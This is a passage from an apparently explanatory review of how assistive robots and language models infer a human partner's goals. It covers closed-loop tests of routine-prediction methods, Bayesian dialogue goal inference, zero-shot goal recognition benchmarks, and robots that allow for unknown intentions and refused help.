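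They measure help by comparing what happens with what would have happened without the robot:

help = ΔV − ΔC

Here ΔV is the change in the total value of the goals achieved, and ΔC is the change in the total cost of everyone's actions. The robot lowers her cost if it fetches a bowl she was about to fetch, but raises it if it puts the bowl somewhere she has to search for it. The robot can also add value by completing a goal she would have neglected or giving her time for another one.

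Unprompted help then breaks down into seven sub-problems:

| Stage | Sub-problem | Kitchen example |
|---|---|---|
| Grounding | Decide what counts as a goal | Are cereal and oatmeal one kind of breakfast or two? |
| Grounding | Match past actions to goals | Was the milk for the cereal or the coffee? |
| Anticipation | Learn how she pursues each goal | She gets the bowl before the milk |
| Anticipation | Infer her current goal | The bowl is out, so this is probably breakfast |
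| Anticipation | Predict goals she has not started | She usually works at her desk after breakfast |
| Planning | Learn what her actions cost her | She may enjoy making the coffee herself |
| Planning | Choose what the robot should do | Bring the milk now and leave the coffee |

Patel and Chernova know of no earlier method that builds its own set of goals. One of the two families of existing methods for unprompted help infers the partner's goal. These methods work like recognisers that use a fixed list, in that the robot waits until one goal is probable enough to act on. By then the partner may have nearly finished, and the robot can't prepare for anything the partner hasn't begun.

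Routine-predicting methods need no goal library and can predict a person's actions hours ahead. They have the robot do the predicted action first, but they do not record what the action is for. If the person decides to eat at the counter, a robot that has learned only "the bowl goes to the table at 8:10" will still plan to take it to the table. These methods also treat everything the person normally does as something they are equally happy to hand over.

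### What happens when the user responds

Researchers had usually tested routine prediction offline, by replaying a recorded day and checking each prediction against what the person did. The person in the recording never reacts to the robot. Patel and Chernova identify two ways such tests mislead.

One problem is drift. A bowl in the wrong place creates a situation that was not in the training data, so the robot's next prediction is more likely to be wrong too. In a mathematical model of this drift, the robot starts with an error rate ε₀, and every error raises the rate by k. After (1 − ε₀) ÷ k errors, the robot is wrong at every step. If ε₀ is 0.20 and k is 0.05, that takes 16 errors, and the probability that it happens within about 157 steps is at least 95%. The model leaves out recovery, such as when a person puts the bowl back and so returns the kitchen to a state the robot was trained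 on.

A model learned from observed behaviour can also fall short because good help changes what people want to do. Patel and Chernova give the example of a busy person who always has scrambled eggs, toast and hash browns. If the robot takes over the toast and hash browns, she may have time to make an omelette with vegetables. A robot whose model is fitted only to her recorded breakfasts won't be ready to help with the omelette.

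The evaluation was therefore a closed-loop test, in which the robot's actions affected what a simulated user did next. The user's routines came from HOMER+, a dataset of three simulated households based on patterns that people had described online. The robot could only move objects, and the user skipped any move the robot had already made correctly. The methods retrained every five days on everything that had happened, including the robot's own moves.

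There were two versions of the user. The scripted user kept to the routine and fetched objects from wherever the robot had left them. The adapting user was a language model, OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini. When the robot did something unexpected, this user decided whether to leave the object, put it back or take it to where it would be needed next.

Two published methods, SLaTe-PRO and STREAK, had done well offline, with F1 scores of 0.634 and 0.677. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both wrong moves and missed opportunities. The scores fell to 0.264 and 0.296 with the scripted user, and to 0.216 and 0.002 with the adapting user. Patel and Chernova had helped develop SLaTe-PRO, so they were criticising their own work too.

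The table shows the effect on the user, as a share of the moves she would have made alone. "Disturbed" moves are ones she still had to make, but from the wrong place. The plain language model is gpt-4o-mini, which predicts her next moves from up to 14 days of records. The oracle is a robot that is given her future moves and acts just before each one.

| Method | Net moves saved, adapting user | Disturbed, adapting user | Net moves saved, scripted user | Disturbed, scripted user |
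|---|---|---|---|---|
| SLaTe-PRO | 2.1% | 18.1% | 16.6% | 11.8% |
| STREAK | −159.9% | 10.6% | 20.3% | 48.3% |
| Plain language model | −174.5% | 62.1% | 19.5% | 25.2% |
| GAP | 17.7% | 11.7% | 30.8% | 10.1% |
| Oracle | 44.4% | 8.2% | 51.3% | 8.8% |

With STREAK, the simulated adapting user made about 160% more moves than it would have made alone, enough that a real person would probably have switched the robot off. Patel and Chernova had already limited STREAK to two actions at a time to keep it from running out of control.

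Part of the cause is that the robot's mistakes become training data, so it may learn its own errors as if they were the user's habits. Removing the robot moves that the user had rejected from the training data did not solve this. With the scripted user, it reduced the net moves saved by 14.3 percentage points, probably because the data then looked even less like the home where the robot was working. When SLaTe-PRO watched without acting until the last five days, it saved 24.2% of the scripted user's moves, up from 16.6%. STREAK did much worse under the same arrangement, saving only 0.4%.

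### How GAP works

GAP, which stands for Grounding, Anticipation and Planning, is Patel and Chernova's own method. It uses a different technique for each stage:

1. A language model reads each day's list of moves, divides it into activities and names them. It can also merge or rename goals. If "cereal for breakfast" turns out to include oatmeal on some days, it can widen the name.
2. For each goal, GAP builds a graph of the usual steps, with the probability that one follows another and the typical time of each.
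3. A particle filter tracks what she is doing now. It keeps 1,000 guesses about which goals are in progress, and favours those that best explain each new move. If she undoes something the robot did, guesses that had counted the step as done lose weight.
4. A transformer, the type of neural network behind language models, predicts which goal she will start next and when.
5. A planner proposes moves from both sources. It checks that earlier steps are complete, that it isn't too early, and that she has tended to accept this kind of help.

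The goals therefore come from her own behaviour, but engineers still chose GAP's stages, the form of its graphs and its rules for when to act. The probabilities and times come from data. This hand-written structure lets GAP work with a few weeks of records from one household, whereas ToMnet had to learn nearly everything from examples.

GAP saved about 40% as many moves as the oracle with the adapting user and 60% as many with the scripted one. Its results varied little between the three households. Most of its moves served a goal already in progress, but about a quarter with the adapting user and a third with the scripted one prepared for a future goal. The moves for future goals were less reliable. With the adapting user, 53% of them were correct, compared with 62% of those for current goals. GAP also adjusts how early it acts until the user reverses about one in three of its placements,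 which a real person may find too many.

The evidence that the older methods lose accuracy is fairly strong, because they did so with both the scripted user and the one simulated by gpt-4o-mini. The evidence that they create more work than they save is weaker. The scripted user never puts anything back, so its net figure can't be negative. The large negative figures depend entirely on how often gpt-4o-mini undid the robot's moves. It had instructions to save effort and to undo a move only if leaving the object there would do harm or the user had no foreseeable use for it. Whether people would behave the same way is unknown, and Patel and Chernova say that user studies should check this.

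GAP names the goals with gpt-4o-mini, the same model used for the user. This shared model can't alone explain why GAP did well, because the plain language model had the same advantage and did worst of all. However, gpt-4o-mini is small and old by the standards of 2026, so its failure as a robot is weak evidence about current models. GAP also learns directly from rejected moves, which the older methods could not do, according to Patel and Chernova. The comparison doesn't show how much of GAP's lead comes from this and how much from reasoning about goals.

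The test left out changes in what people want, so its results don't cover the omelette example. It also left out the user's awareness of where things are. GAP doesn't track what she believes, so moving an object while she is elsewhere can leave her with a false belief about its location. A robot that puts her bowl on the table before breakfast, for example, saves her a trip only if she looks at the table before going to the cupboard. Patel and Chernova treat having to search for moved objects as extra effort for the user, and suggest theory of mind and communication as extensions.

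### A learned policy with real people

Andriella, Falcone and Rossi (2024), in *Enhancing Robot Assistive Behaviour with Reinforcement Learning and Theory of Mind*, did test a learned policy on people, though on a much smaller task. Participants at a technology fair played a memory game, turning over 24 cards to find matching pairs, while a Furhat robot with an animated face gave hints. The robot had used reinforcement learning to learn how much help to give: none, a column, a row or the exact card. It was trained in simulation with an artificial player that had imperfect memory and accepted every hint.

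The theory of mind was a separate hand-written layer that tracked which cards the player had turned over. If she had seen the shark several times without finding its pair, the layer treated that pair as her target. The robot then gave a hint about the shark and explained why.

Of the 56 participants, half played with this robot and half with one that had the same learned policy but no such layer. The results favoured the full system on most measures:

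| Measure | With theory of mind | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Turns to finish | 55 | 58 |
| Time to finish | 159 seconds | 187 seconds |
| Share of first-card hints followed | 92% | 86% |
| Amount of help per turn (weighted) | 0.27 | 0.34 |

Participants also rated the full system higher for recognising, predicting and adapting to their thoughts, but not significantly higher for social competence.

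These differences are modest, and the statistical evidence for them is weaker than it appears. Andriella and colleagues acknowledge that they tested many measures without correcting for the number of tests. The t value for the number of turns was 1.71, but a two-sided test at the usual 5% level requires about 2.0. The comparison also favoured the full system, because the other robot chose its first-card hints at random and never explained them. A player may have followed the full system's hints because the robot had inferred what she was looking for, or just because it gave her a reason. Both robots used the same learned policy, so any benefit came from the full system's hand-written part.

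## Using language models to read a partner's goals

Patel and Chernova's GAP used a language model to sort a person's day into activities, so engineers didn't have to specify, for example, that milk goes with cereal. Some researchers go much further and argue that a language model's general knowledge can replace much of what engineers write by hand, including the candidate goals and the probability that someone with a given goal would take a given action.

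The argument for using language models is strongest when there are too many goals to list. *Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (Ma, Qu and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a robot gathering ingredients for a cake when one person can't eat gluten and another wants strawberries. An engineer could allow for both, but not for every preference a user might have. *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (Gelpí, Xue and Cunningham, 2025) makes a similar point about inverse planning, which usually requires researchers to define the possible mental states in advance.

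### Judging, proposing and choosing

A language model can judge how likely an action or remark is under each goal, propose the goals, or choose the robot's actions directly.

A language model that judges likelihoods supplies the term P(action | goal) in Bayes' rule. Ramírez and Geffner calculated this term from the costs of plans. *Who Knows What* (2026) cites BIP-ALM, a 2024 system that added likelihoods from a language model to inverse planning, and LIMP, which applied language-based inverse planning to social interactions. *Overcoming Multi-step Complexity in Multimodal Theory-of-Mind Reasoning* (2025) uses a language model to approximate the probability of an action given both the person's goal and their belief. The rest of the calculation is the same as in Baker and colleagues' work.

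Proposing goals is a separate problem, because Bayes' rule can only compare goals that are already on the list. *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* (2024) points out that faster inverse planning doesn't solve this problem. Its method quickly guesses goals from what is visible, then uses inverse planning to discard those that don't fit the person's actions. A language model is an obvious source of such guesses.

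A language model can also read a description of the situation and choose the robot's next action without separately estimating the partner's goal. Saad, Murukannaiah and Singh (2025), in *Theory of Mind in Action*, tested this in a grid world where a simulated person needs keys to reach a gem. In one scenario, she walks up to a red door and says, "Can you get the red key?" The gem is behind both that door and a yellow one, so a good assistant brings both keys. Given seven worked examples, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 performed about as well on 20 such scenarios as 52 human participants, who had less detailed guidance. The weakness is that an engineer has no probabilities to check, only the explanation the model writes.

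Some systems combine these roles with conventional planning. In *HINT-Plan* (2026), a vision-language model uses images of a simulated home to infer what a person is about to do. For example, after she moves one piece of tableware to the sink, the model has to infer that she will move another. The robot's planner then avoids objects and places she is likely to need.

### GOOD: role-playing the user

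Ma and colleagues' method, GOOD (Goals from Open-ended Dialogue), uses a language model both to propose goals and to judge them. After each exchange with the user, the program goes through these steps:

1. For every goal on its current list, it prompts the model to role-play a person with that goal. It then reads off the probability the model gives to each word or part of a word in the user's actual reply. Multiplying these gives P(reply | goal).
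2. It applies Bayes' rule to get a probability for each goal.
3. If none of the listed goals explains the reply well, it asks the model to propose more. It also removes goals that no longer fit.
4. It recalculates the probabilities and asks a language model to choose actions that serve the most probable goals.

To decide when the list needs new goals, Ma and colleagues include an "Unspecified Goal", for which the model role-plays a person without being told what she wants. If this explains the reply better than any listed goal, the list is probably missing something. Suppose it contains only cocoa and noodles, with equal prior probabilities for all three options. With invented likelihoods, the calculation might go as follows:

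| Reply | P(reply given cocoa) | P(reply given noodles) | P(reply given unspecified) | Most probable goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I'd like something sweet" | 0.0040 | 0.0002 | 0.0010 | Cocoa, 0.77 |
| "I'd like something refreshing" | 0.0001 | 0.00005 | 0.0008 | Unspecified, 0.84 |

The first reply points to cocoa, while the second leads the program to look for new goals, such as lemonade. Unusual wording does little harm because it makes the reply less probable under every goal.

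Ma and colleagues tested GOOD with simulated users in a grocery shop and a simulated home. They compared it with a version that had a goal list but asked the model which goal was most likely instead of using Bayesian inference, and with one that had no goal list and acted on the conversation alone. GOOD clearly outperformed the version that asked the model directly. Human raters found no significant difference between GOOD and the version without goals in either setting, although a language model used as a judge preferred GOOD in the grocery shop. So if a robot keeps a list of goals, it helps to calculate their probabilities with Bayesian inference, but the study gives little evidence that people get better help from a robot that keeps such a list.

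GOOD's inference step also scored about 94% on multiple-choice questions, but this test was easier than a robot's task of working out what someone wants from an indirect remark. The "reply" in the test was the wording of the correct choice, and the candidate goals were rephrasings of all the choices, so the model only had to match a statement to its paraphrase.

Calculating P(reply | goal) requires access to the model's probabilities for text it did not write, so Ma and colleagues used an open model, Llama 3 8B. *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (Ma, Qu and colleagues, 2025) describes a later version that avoids this requirement. It asks a language model which of two sets of goals is more likely, repeats this for other pairs, and records each set's wins and losses. A set with α points for wins and β for losses scores α ÷ (α + β), so 6 points for wins and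 2 for losses give 0.75. The method also calculates how uncertain each score is, and the robot can ask more questions about sets that are still in doubt.

On 30 multiple-choice questions, this tournament method always chose correctly when a paraphrase of the right answer was on the list. Asking a model directly for the most likely goal, or for the probability of each goal, gave the right answer 56–63% of the time. When a model had to generate the candidates itself, the tournament's accuracy fell to 33%. Part of the drop may be due to the questions, because a model that answered them directly got only 37% right, but the tournament also can't choose the right goal if the model never generates it.

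In the later study's shopping, household and coding tests, at least one version of GOOD matched or beat systems without a goal list, at a somewhat higher cost per exchange. The users were again simulated, and language models did most of the scoring. GOOD learns only from what the user says, so it can't learn anything from a person silently opening the cupboard where the cups are kept. BALI, the method in *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2025), addresses this gap by using both words and actions.

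### Building with a partner whose goal is hidden

The system in *Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human-Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals* (August 2026) learns from actions. A person and a robot arm take turns placing nine coloured pieces in a 4×4×4 grid. Each has a picture of how the finished structure should look from their own side, but can't see the other's picture. A piece that fits the robot's picture may therefore conflict with the person's.

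The robot starts with four pictures the person might be trying to make, each with a probability of 0.25. The language model compares the person's moves with those it predicts for each picture. If she places a blue piece on the left, the pictures that call for one there become more probable. Using the language model avoids solving a separate decision problem for each picture, which inverse planning would normally require.

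The robot passes the resulting probabilities to a planner, which is also a language model. The planner first chooses a subgoal, such as completing the bottom layer, and then a specific placement. The robot and the person can also talk, and another language model turns her suggestions into possible placements.

Several parts of the system remain symbolic. The program keeps an exact record of which piece occupies which cell, and the researchers supply the candidate pictures. A hand-written program checks every move before the arm makes it, and rejects any that reuses a piece, places one outside the workspace, overlaps another piece or leaves a piece unsupported. It then reports the broken rule to the planner, which can try again. These checks don't prevent the language model from choosing a move that follows the rules but is still poor.

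Five graduate students each worked with this robot, a version that did not estimate their picture, and a policy trained by reinforcement learning. The language model was GPT-5.4 nano, a small model that the researchers chose for its speed and low cost.

| Robot | Participants who finished | Mean steps | Mean trust afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model with goal inference | 5 of 5 | 5.2 | 84.9 |
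| Language model without goal inference | 5 of 5 | 6.4 | 81.1 |
| Reinforcement learning | 1 of 5 | 10.2 | 57.1 |

The mean trust score before the experiment was 68.6. Four participants gave up on the learned policy out of frustration, so its step count comes mostly from unfinished attempts.

The advantage over the learned policy is large even for such a small study. The benefit of goal inference is much less certain, because it amounts to 1.2 steps across five people. The robot updated its estimate only twice per task, and people could tell it where to put a piece. But the average probability of the correct picture rose with each update, which suggests the inference worked as intended.

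Simulations help explain why the learned policy failed. It succeeded in all ten runs with another learned policy, taking only five steps on average, but failed every time with the language-model planner. It had probably learned conventions that only its training partner shared. Two language-model planners working together succeeded in 60% of runs, while every person who worked with a language-model planner succeeded, so the participants may have done much of the coordinating themselves.

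### Does the model follow the evidence?

A language model may be guessing a partner's goal from what people usually want, not from what the partner has done. *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models* (Gusmão, Oren and colleagues, 2026) tested for this by varying how much of a plan the models were given. If a model relies on prior knowledge alone, its accuracy should stay about the same as the evidence grows.

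Gusmão and colleagues used four standard planning domains, in which agents stack blocks, move around a campus, deliver packages by truck or move containers at a dock. Each prompt contained the full description of the actions, the initial state, the candidate goals and the observed actions. They tested the models "zero-shot", meaning without examples or special training. Each model had to score every goal, list the goals tied for the highest score, and then explain its reasoning. The researchers compared the models with a landmark method, which scores each goal by the share of its necessary actions that the agent has already done.

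An answer counted as accurate if the true goal was among those tied for first place, so a model could raise its accuracy by naming more goals. Precision corrects for this by dividing the credit among the tied goals. If a model ties five goals for first place and one is right, its answer is accurate but its precision is only 20%.

| Method | Accuracy, 10% of actions seen | Goals returned | Precision | Accuracy, all actions seen | Goals returned | Precision |
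|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landmarks | 44.8% | 1.3 | 39.4% | 98.8% | 1.2 | 89.1% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 67.3% | 4.9 | 27.6% | 96.9% | 1.3 | 94.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 47.3% | 4.6 | 14.9% | 78.5% | 1.3 | 66.3% |
| GPT-4o | 44.3% | 4.1 | 16.4% | 44.8% | 1.8 | 32.1% |

With a tenth of the actions, GPT-OSS-20B's apparent lead over the landmark method is weak, because it returned nearly four times as many goals and was less precise. The scores of GPT-5.4 and GPT-4o at that level are weaker still, since picking a goal at random would give a precision of about 10%. GPT-4o was always accurate on the campus problems, but these had only two candidate goals, and with little evidence it nearly always returned both.

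GPT-4o's accuracy hardly changed when it was given the whole plan, so the objection holds for that model. It tended to favour the first goal on the list, and its explanations often contradicted its scores. In one case it gave every goal the same score and explained that none of them mentioned a certain block, although several did. GPT-OSS-20B did use the evidence, and with the whole plan it was more precise than the landmark method. A fifth model, Qwen 3.5-9B, often returned nothing and reached only 24.5%.

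Although GPT-OSS-20B is a small open model, it did better than GPT-5.4. The most likely explanation is that it reasoned more before answering. Gusmão and colleagues don't state a reasoning setting, but they do report output length in tokens (words or parts of words). GPT-OSS-20B produced about 7,000 to 11,000 tokens per problem, while GPT-5.4 produced only about 1,200. GPT-5.4 needed nearly that many to list some 14 goals with scores and add an explanation, so it probably did little or no reasoning first. Because the prompt asked for scores before the explanation, a model that didn't reason beforehand had to score the goals before working out where the blocks ended up.

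That much reasoning takes time. The landmark method took about 3 seconds per problem, GPT-4o about 10 and GPT-5.4 about 16. GPT-OSS-20B took between 98 and 134 seconds, but it ran on a local machine with a modest graphics card, so those times don't show how fast it would be on better hardware. Even 16 seconds is too long for a person reaching for a brush to wait. In *Evaluating Generative Models as Interactive Emergent Representations of Human-Like Collaborative Behavior* (Shaji, Hassan and colleagues, 2026), people who played a cooperative game with language-model agents also complained about slow responses, among other things.

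The problems with missing actions were harder than necessary because the prompt didn't include a warning that the list of actions might have gaps. If the list shows someone putting down a cup but leaves out picking it up, the sequence looks impossible. In one such case GPT-OSS-20B gave every goal the same score, and in another Qwen 3.5-9B labeled the sequence impossible and stopped.

The study also leaves the main argument for language models largely untested, because every prompt included the hand-written actions and candidate goals. The models replaced only the recognition algorithm. If engineers have already written these descriptions, the landmark method is faster and usually more reliable. A language model has more to offer in a kitchen where nobody has described the actions, and where general knowledge about tea and toast helps more than it does with stacks of lettered blocks.

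A newer test, *Do You Even Know What I Want?* (November 2026), asked models to name the facts a person was trying to bring about, given her plan. Some of these facts had been hidden from the robot. In a planetary rover domain, Qwen identified 88% of all the goal facts and 75% of the hidden ones. Gemma had the weakest result, 47% and 30%, in a satellite domain. The researchers also wanted to see whether the models would ask clarifying questions without being told to, and none did. Much stronger models than those in either study are now available, so the scores are a poor guide to what is possible today.

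### Keeping the arithmetic outside the model

Another way to make a language model follow the evidence is to have it do only part of the inference. In LAIP, a method from Gelpí and colleagues, the model proposes hypotheses and estimates how likely each action is under each one. Ordinary code then applies Bayes' rule.

A test of LAIP adapted Baker and colleagues' food-truck experiment. A person can see an open Chinese restaurant but walks on until she can see that the Japanese one is closed, then goes back and eats Chinese food. The best explanation is that she likes Japanese food most, then Chinese, then Mexican. LAIP with GPT-4o gave this explanation, one of 20 hypotheses, a probability of 48.4%. The same model gave it 11.9% when prompted to reason step by step and 1.2% when asked directly. Two other prompting methods increased the estimated probability that she preferred Chinese food, apparently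 because she ended up eating it.

In a second experiment, Gelpí and colleagues compared seven language models with an exact Bayesian calculation. When code did the last step, applying Bayes' rule, the results of all seven correlated significantly with the exact answers. When the models did that step themselves, only the results of the three strongest correlated significantly. When the models were asked for the answer directly, none of their results did. Smaller models gained most from leaving the arithmetic to code, which is useful for a robot that has to run its model on board.

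On 300 questions about people searching for objects in an apartment, GPT-4's accuracy rose from 34.0% to 67.5% with LAIP, compared with 74.0% for humans. But when the person in the scenario had a false belief, accuracy rose only from 42.7% to 46.6%.

### Does it help to predict the partner's next action?

*Observe, Share, or Predict?* (Szlatincsán, Ziliotto and colleagues, 2026) tests whether language-model planners work together better if they have to predict each other's actions. A robot and a simulated person, each controlled by its own copy of the same planner, carried out 1,000 household tasks in simulated homes. They couldn't discuss their plans. The researchers varied whether each could see the other's actions when they were in the same room, whether they pooled what they knew about where objects were, and whether each had to predict the other's next action before choosing its own.

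Prediction lowered the success rate in 15 of 16 comparisons. The table shows the results with no shared information and with both kinds.

| Planner | Nothing shared | Nothing shared, with prediction | Both shared | Both shared, with prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 60.9% | 55.0% | 62.3% | 57.2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 76.0% | 72.9% | 77.5% | 72.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 80.4% | 76.0% | 81.1% | 78.6% |
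| DeepSeek V3.2 | 82.3% | 75.2% | 82.4% | 80.0% |

Each figure comes from a single run, so a two-point difference means little by itself, but the pattern is too consistent to be chance. It also appeared in all four comparisons where the two Llama planners knew every object's position.

Seeing the partner was more useful. It reduced unnecessary work for all four planners when they shared nothing else. For DeepSeek, unnecessary actions fell from 38.2% to 28.1% of all actions. Pooling knowledge about objects mainly saved time, because neither agent had to search for what the other had already found. The weakest planner did worse with pooled knowledge alone, perhaps because it couldn't detect that its partner had moved the objects.

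Szlatincsán and colleagues suggest that the planners committed too early. A planner that predicts its partner will fetch the plates may leave them, and if the prediction is wrong, nobody fetches them. Even with complete information about the home, the Llama planners correctly predicted the type of the partner's next action less than half the time. Accuracy was higher when the scoring also accepted the action already under way, but recognising a current action, such as walking, doesn't require prediction.

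Some of the harm may come from the set-up. A planner could produce at most 250 tokens per step, so making a prediction left it less room to reason about its own action. The prompt also became longer, and the "person" was another language model. The results are stronger evidence against adding a prediction to a short prompt than against modelling a partner.

They also don't contradict the August 2026 construction study. In that study, the right placements depended on the person's picture, which the robot didn't have, so even a rough estimate of it could improve the robot's choices. In the household tasks, both planners already had the shared goal. Predictions could add only who would do what next, which the planners could often determine more reliably by observation.

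## When the partner wants something that is not on the list

The language models in those household tests were at least given the goal. A robot often isn't, and if the person's real goal is not among the ones it is considering, Bayes' rule does not reveal that the goal is missing.

Suppose a robot knows only two goals, tea and coffee, and considers them equally probable. The person starts making soup and takes out a knife. Someone making tea might occasionally want a knife for a lemon, so the robot's model gives this action a probability of 0.02 for tea and 0.005 for coffee. The robot then calculates:

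P(tea | knife) = (0.5 × 0.02) ÷ (0.5 × 0.02 + 0.5 × 0.005) = 0.8

The knife fits both goals badly, but dividing by the total keeps only the ratio between their probabilities. If her next action fits them just as badly, the probability of tea rises to 0.94. The robot becomes more confident that she wants tea as the evidence against both goals grows, and it may well start making it.

Albrecht and Stone point out in *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* that the probabilities assigned to a list of models only compare those models with one another. All the probability can therefore go to a model that is almost completely wrong, as long as it doesn't rule out what the person did. The results on correct beliefs in *Belief and Truth in Hypothesised Behaviours* (2015) assume that the list includes the agent's true type.

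Recent work often makes the same assumption. Gusmão and colleagues define goal recognition over a finite list that contains the true goal. *GRAIL* (Elhadad, Meneguzzi and Mirsky, 2026) also starts from a finite list and learns a separate policy for each goal from demonstrations, so someone has to demonstrate the soup goal before the robot can recognise it.

### Adding "something else"

A simple repair is to add a third option, "something else", with a prior probability of 0.1. Tea and coffee then get 0.45 each. The robot can't predict what a person with an unknown goal will do, so it gives every action the same likelihood, here 0.1, as if she were choosing evenly among ten actions. After the knife, the three products are 0.45 × 0.02 = 0.009 for tea, 0.45 × 0.005 = 0.00225 for coffee and 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 for something else. Dividing each by their sum gives the third row of this table:

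| Options | Unusual actions seen | Tea | Coffee | Something else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tea and coffee only | 1 | 0.80 | 0.20 | none |
| Tea and coffee only | 2 | 0.94 | 0.06 | none |
| With "something else" | 1 | 0.42 | 0.11 | 0.47 |
| With "something else" | 2 | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.84 |

The robot now has a reason to wait or ask. The extra option also does little harm when she does want tea. If she takes an action with a likelihood of 0.5 if she wants tea and 0.05 if she wants coffee, the probability of tea still rises to 0.87.

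However, the robot still doesn't know that she is making soup. It can't predict her next step, fetch a bowl or check whether she has a false belief about where the bowls are. The result also depends on the flat likelihood, which someone made up. If it were 0.02 instead of 0.1, tea would keep a probability of 0.68 after the knife. And if she starts the soup by filling the kettle for stock, and that action has a likelihood of 0.5 for both drinks, the probability of "something else" falls from 0.10 to 0.02.

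GOOD, by Ma and colleagues, includes a version of this option for dialogue, an "Unspecified Goal" that prompts the program to look for new goals.

In *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020) have the robot estimate how well any of its hypotheses explains the person's actions. They use β, which measures how strongly people prefer the actions that best serve their goals. Ramírez and Geffner fixed β in advance, but Bobu and colleagues estimate it together with what the person wants. If β is low for every hypothesis, the person's actions look almost random under all of them, which suggests that the robot's hypotheses leave out something she cares about.

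For example, suppose taking out the knife is a detour with Δ = 4 for tea and Δ = 5 for coffee. If β is 1, Ramírez and Geffner's formula gives the action a probability of about 0.018 for tea and 0.007 for coffee. If β is 0, Δ has no effect and both probabilities are 0.5. A robot that began with even odds on the two values of β would now give β = 0 a probability of about 0.98. It should then put little trust in its estimate of about 0.7 for tea over coffee.

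In one of Bobu and colleagues' examples, a person pushes a robot arm down because she wants it to carry cups close to the table. The robot's list of things she might care about doesn't include distance from the table, so it can't explain the push. An ordinary learner would treat the push as evidence about something else, such as how far the arm should stay from her body, and change its behaviour in a way she didn't ask for. In *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (2018), an earlier version of this work, a robot that learned less from corrections it couldn't explain made significantly fewer of these unintended changes, while still learning as well from those it could explain.

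Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that a robot may explain a person's input fairly well with the wrong hypothesis and mistake the rest for noise. This becomes more likely as the robot gets more hypotheses, because almost any single action will fit at least one of them. A longer list of goals therefore makes a missing goal rarer but harder to detect, and the robot may need to watch longer before it notices that no single goal fits everything the partner has done.

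### Allowing for unknown intentions and refused help

Devin and Alami's robot has no "something else" at all, because it assumes that its partner is committed to the shared goal. Görür, Rosman and colleagues (2017), in *Toward Integrating Theory of Mind into Adaptive Decision-Making of Social Robots*, object to two assumptions behind that system and many others:

- Everything a person does serves a goal that the robot or its designers know about.
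- People always accept a robot's help when it offers.

For example, a robot sees a woman looking at her glasses and offers to fetch them. She may be looking at them for another reason, or she may want them but not trust the robot to carry them.

Görür and colleagues use a hidden Markov model to track each action the person might be doing. The robot can't observe an action's state directly, so it estimates the state using the probabilities of moving from one state to another and of making each observation in each state. An action can be not ready, ready, in progress, in need of help, done or aborted. "Aborted" also covers actions the person was never doing.

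At each moment the robot makes four observations about an action: whether its preconditions hold, whether what the person is doing is relevant to it, whether its effects are visible, and whether she has approved or disapproved of the robot's behaviour. The paper works through a short sequence in which the preconditions never hold and the effects never appear:

| Step | What she is doing | Her reaction to the robot | Estimated state |
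|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Something irrelevant to the action | Neutral | Not ready |
| 2 | Something relevant | Neutral | In progress |
| 3 | Something relevant | Neutral | In progress |
| 4 | Something relevant | Neutral | Needs help |
| 5 | Nothing relevant | Disapproval, after the robot offers help | Aborted |

At the end, the robot concludes that she didn't intend this action. If she had refused help but carried on, the robot could have returned the action to "in progress" and concluded that she wanted to do it herself. Her refusal is therefore evidence about her intention, and the robot can get this evidence only by offering help.

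A planner then combines the estimates for all the actions. It is a POMDP whose hidden state is the person's situation, such as "knows where the object is but doesn't have it". The robot gets a reward if she approves and a penalty if she disapproves, so it should offer help only when it is fairly sure she needs it. If her intention is unknown or she has refused, the robot waits for her to act. Like the "something else" option, this lets the robot stay out of her way without knowing what she wants.

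The 2017 test covered only the hidden Markov model. Görür and colleagues used the model to generate 100 sequences of observations, then had it estimate the hidden states from them. It was right 94% of the time. They present this as a consistency check, and it can't show more than that because the artificial person behaved exactly as the model assumes. The test included no real people, no camera errors and no goals from outside the model.

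### Tests at a conveyor belt

*Social Cobots* (Görür, Rosman and colleagues, 2018) presents a revised planner that first estimates whether the person is available, motivated and capable, and then whether she needs help. Her intention may be unrelated to the task, for instance because she is tired or has received another assignment. In simulations, collaboration was more efficient and the robot made fewer unwelcome interventions.

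In *FABRIC*, Görür, Rosman and colleagues (2021) tested the approach with people. Participants sat at a conveyor belt and sorted coloured cubes into containers, following rules they had to memorise. A robot arm could take over a cube at any time, and participants could make a warning gesture if they objected.

In the first study, 14 people each did one task alone, three with the anticipating robot and three with a reactive one. The reactive robot took over whenever the person waited too long, left the workplace or misplaced a cube. The anticipating robot could treat a long pause as a sign of thinking if the person had been doing well, or of tiredness if their performance had dropped.

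The reactive robot received 3.6 times as many warnings as the anticipating robot. Participants rated the anticipating robot higher for timing, adaptation to their needs and trust, although trust was high for both (4.43 and 4.05 out of 5). Both robots raised the share of cubes sorted correctly, with no significant difference between them.

Görür and colleagues also report that efficiency was 57% higher with the anticipating robot, and 21% higher with the reactive one, than when people worked alone. They calculate efficiency by multiplying the task's success rate by the share of all cubes that the person placed correctly herself. A robot that intervenes less will tend to do better on this measure even if the team sorts no more cubes. The warnings are better evidence because they record people's objections as they happened.

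The results support dropping the assumption that people always want help. They provide less evidence about unlisted goals, because everyone had the same sorting task and the robot's model already included it. A participant might lose concentration, but none pursued a different goal, such as building a tower with the cubes.

In a second study, 11 people each completed eight tasks with a fuller system. Before each task, the robot chose among policies for different kinds of worker. Researchers had prepared 20 policies and tested them with 16 simulated types of worker in 28,800 simulated tasks. Participants' trust rose over the session, but they were also getting better at the task, and the study had no other robot for comparison. Görür and colleagues found that the robot couldn't always tell a tired person from a beginner. Two participants said they would rather call for help when they wanted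 it, which would avoid much of the robot's guessing.

### Proposing goals and then checking them

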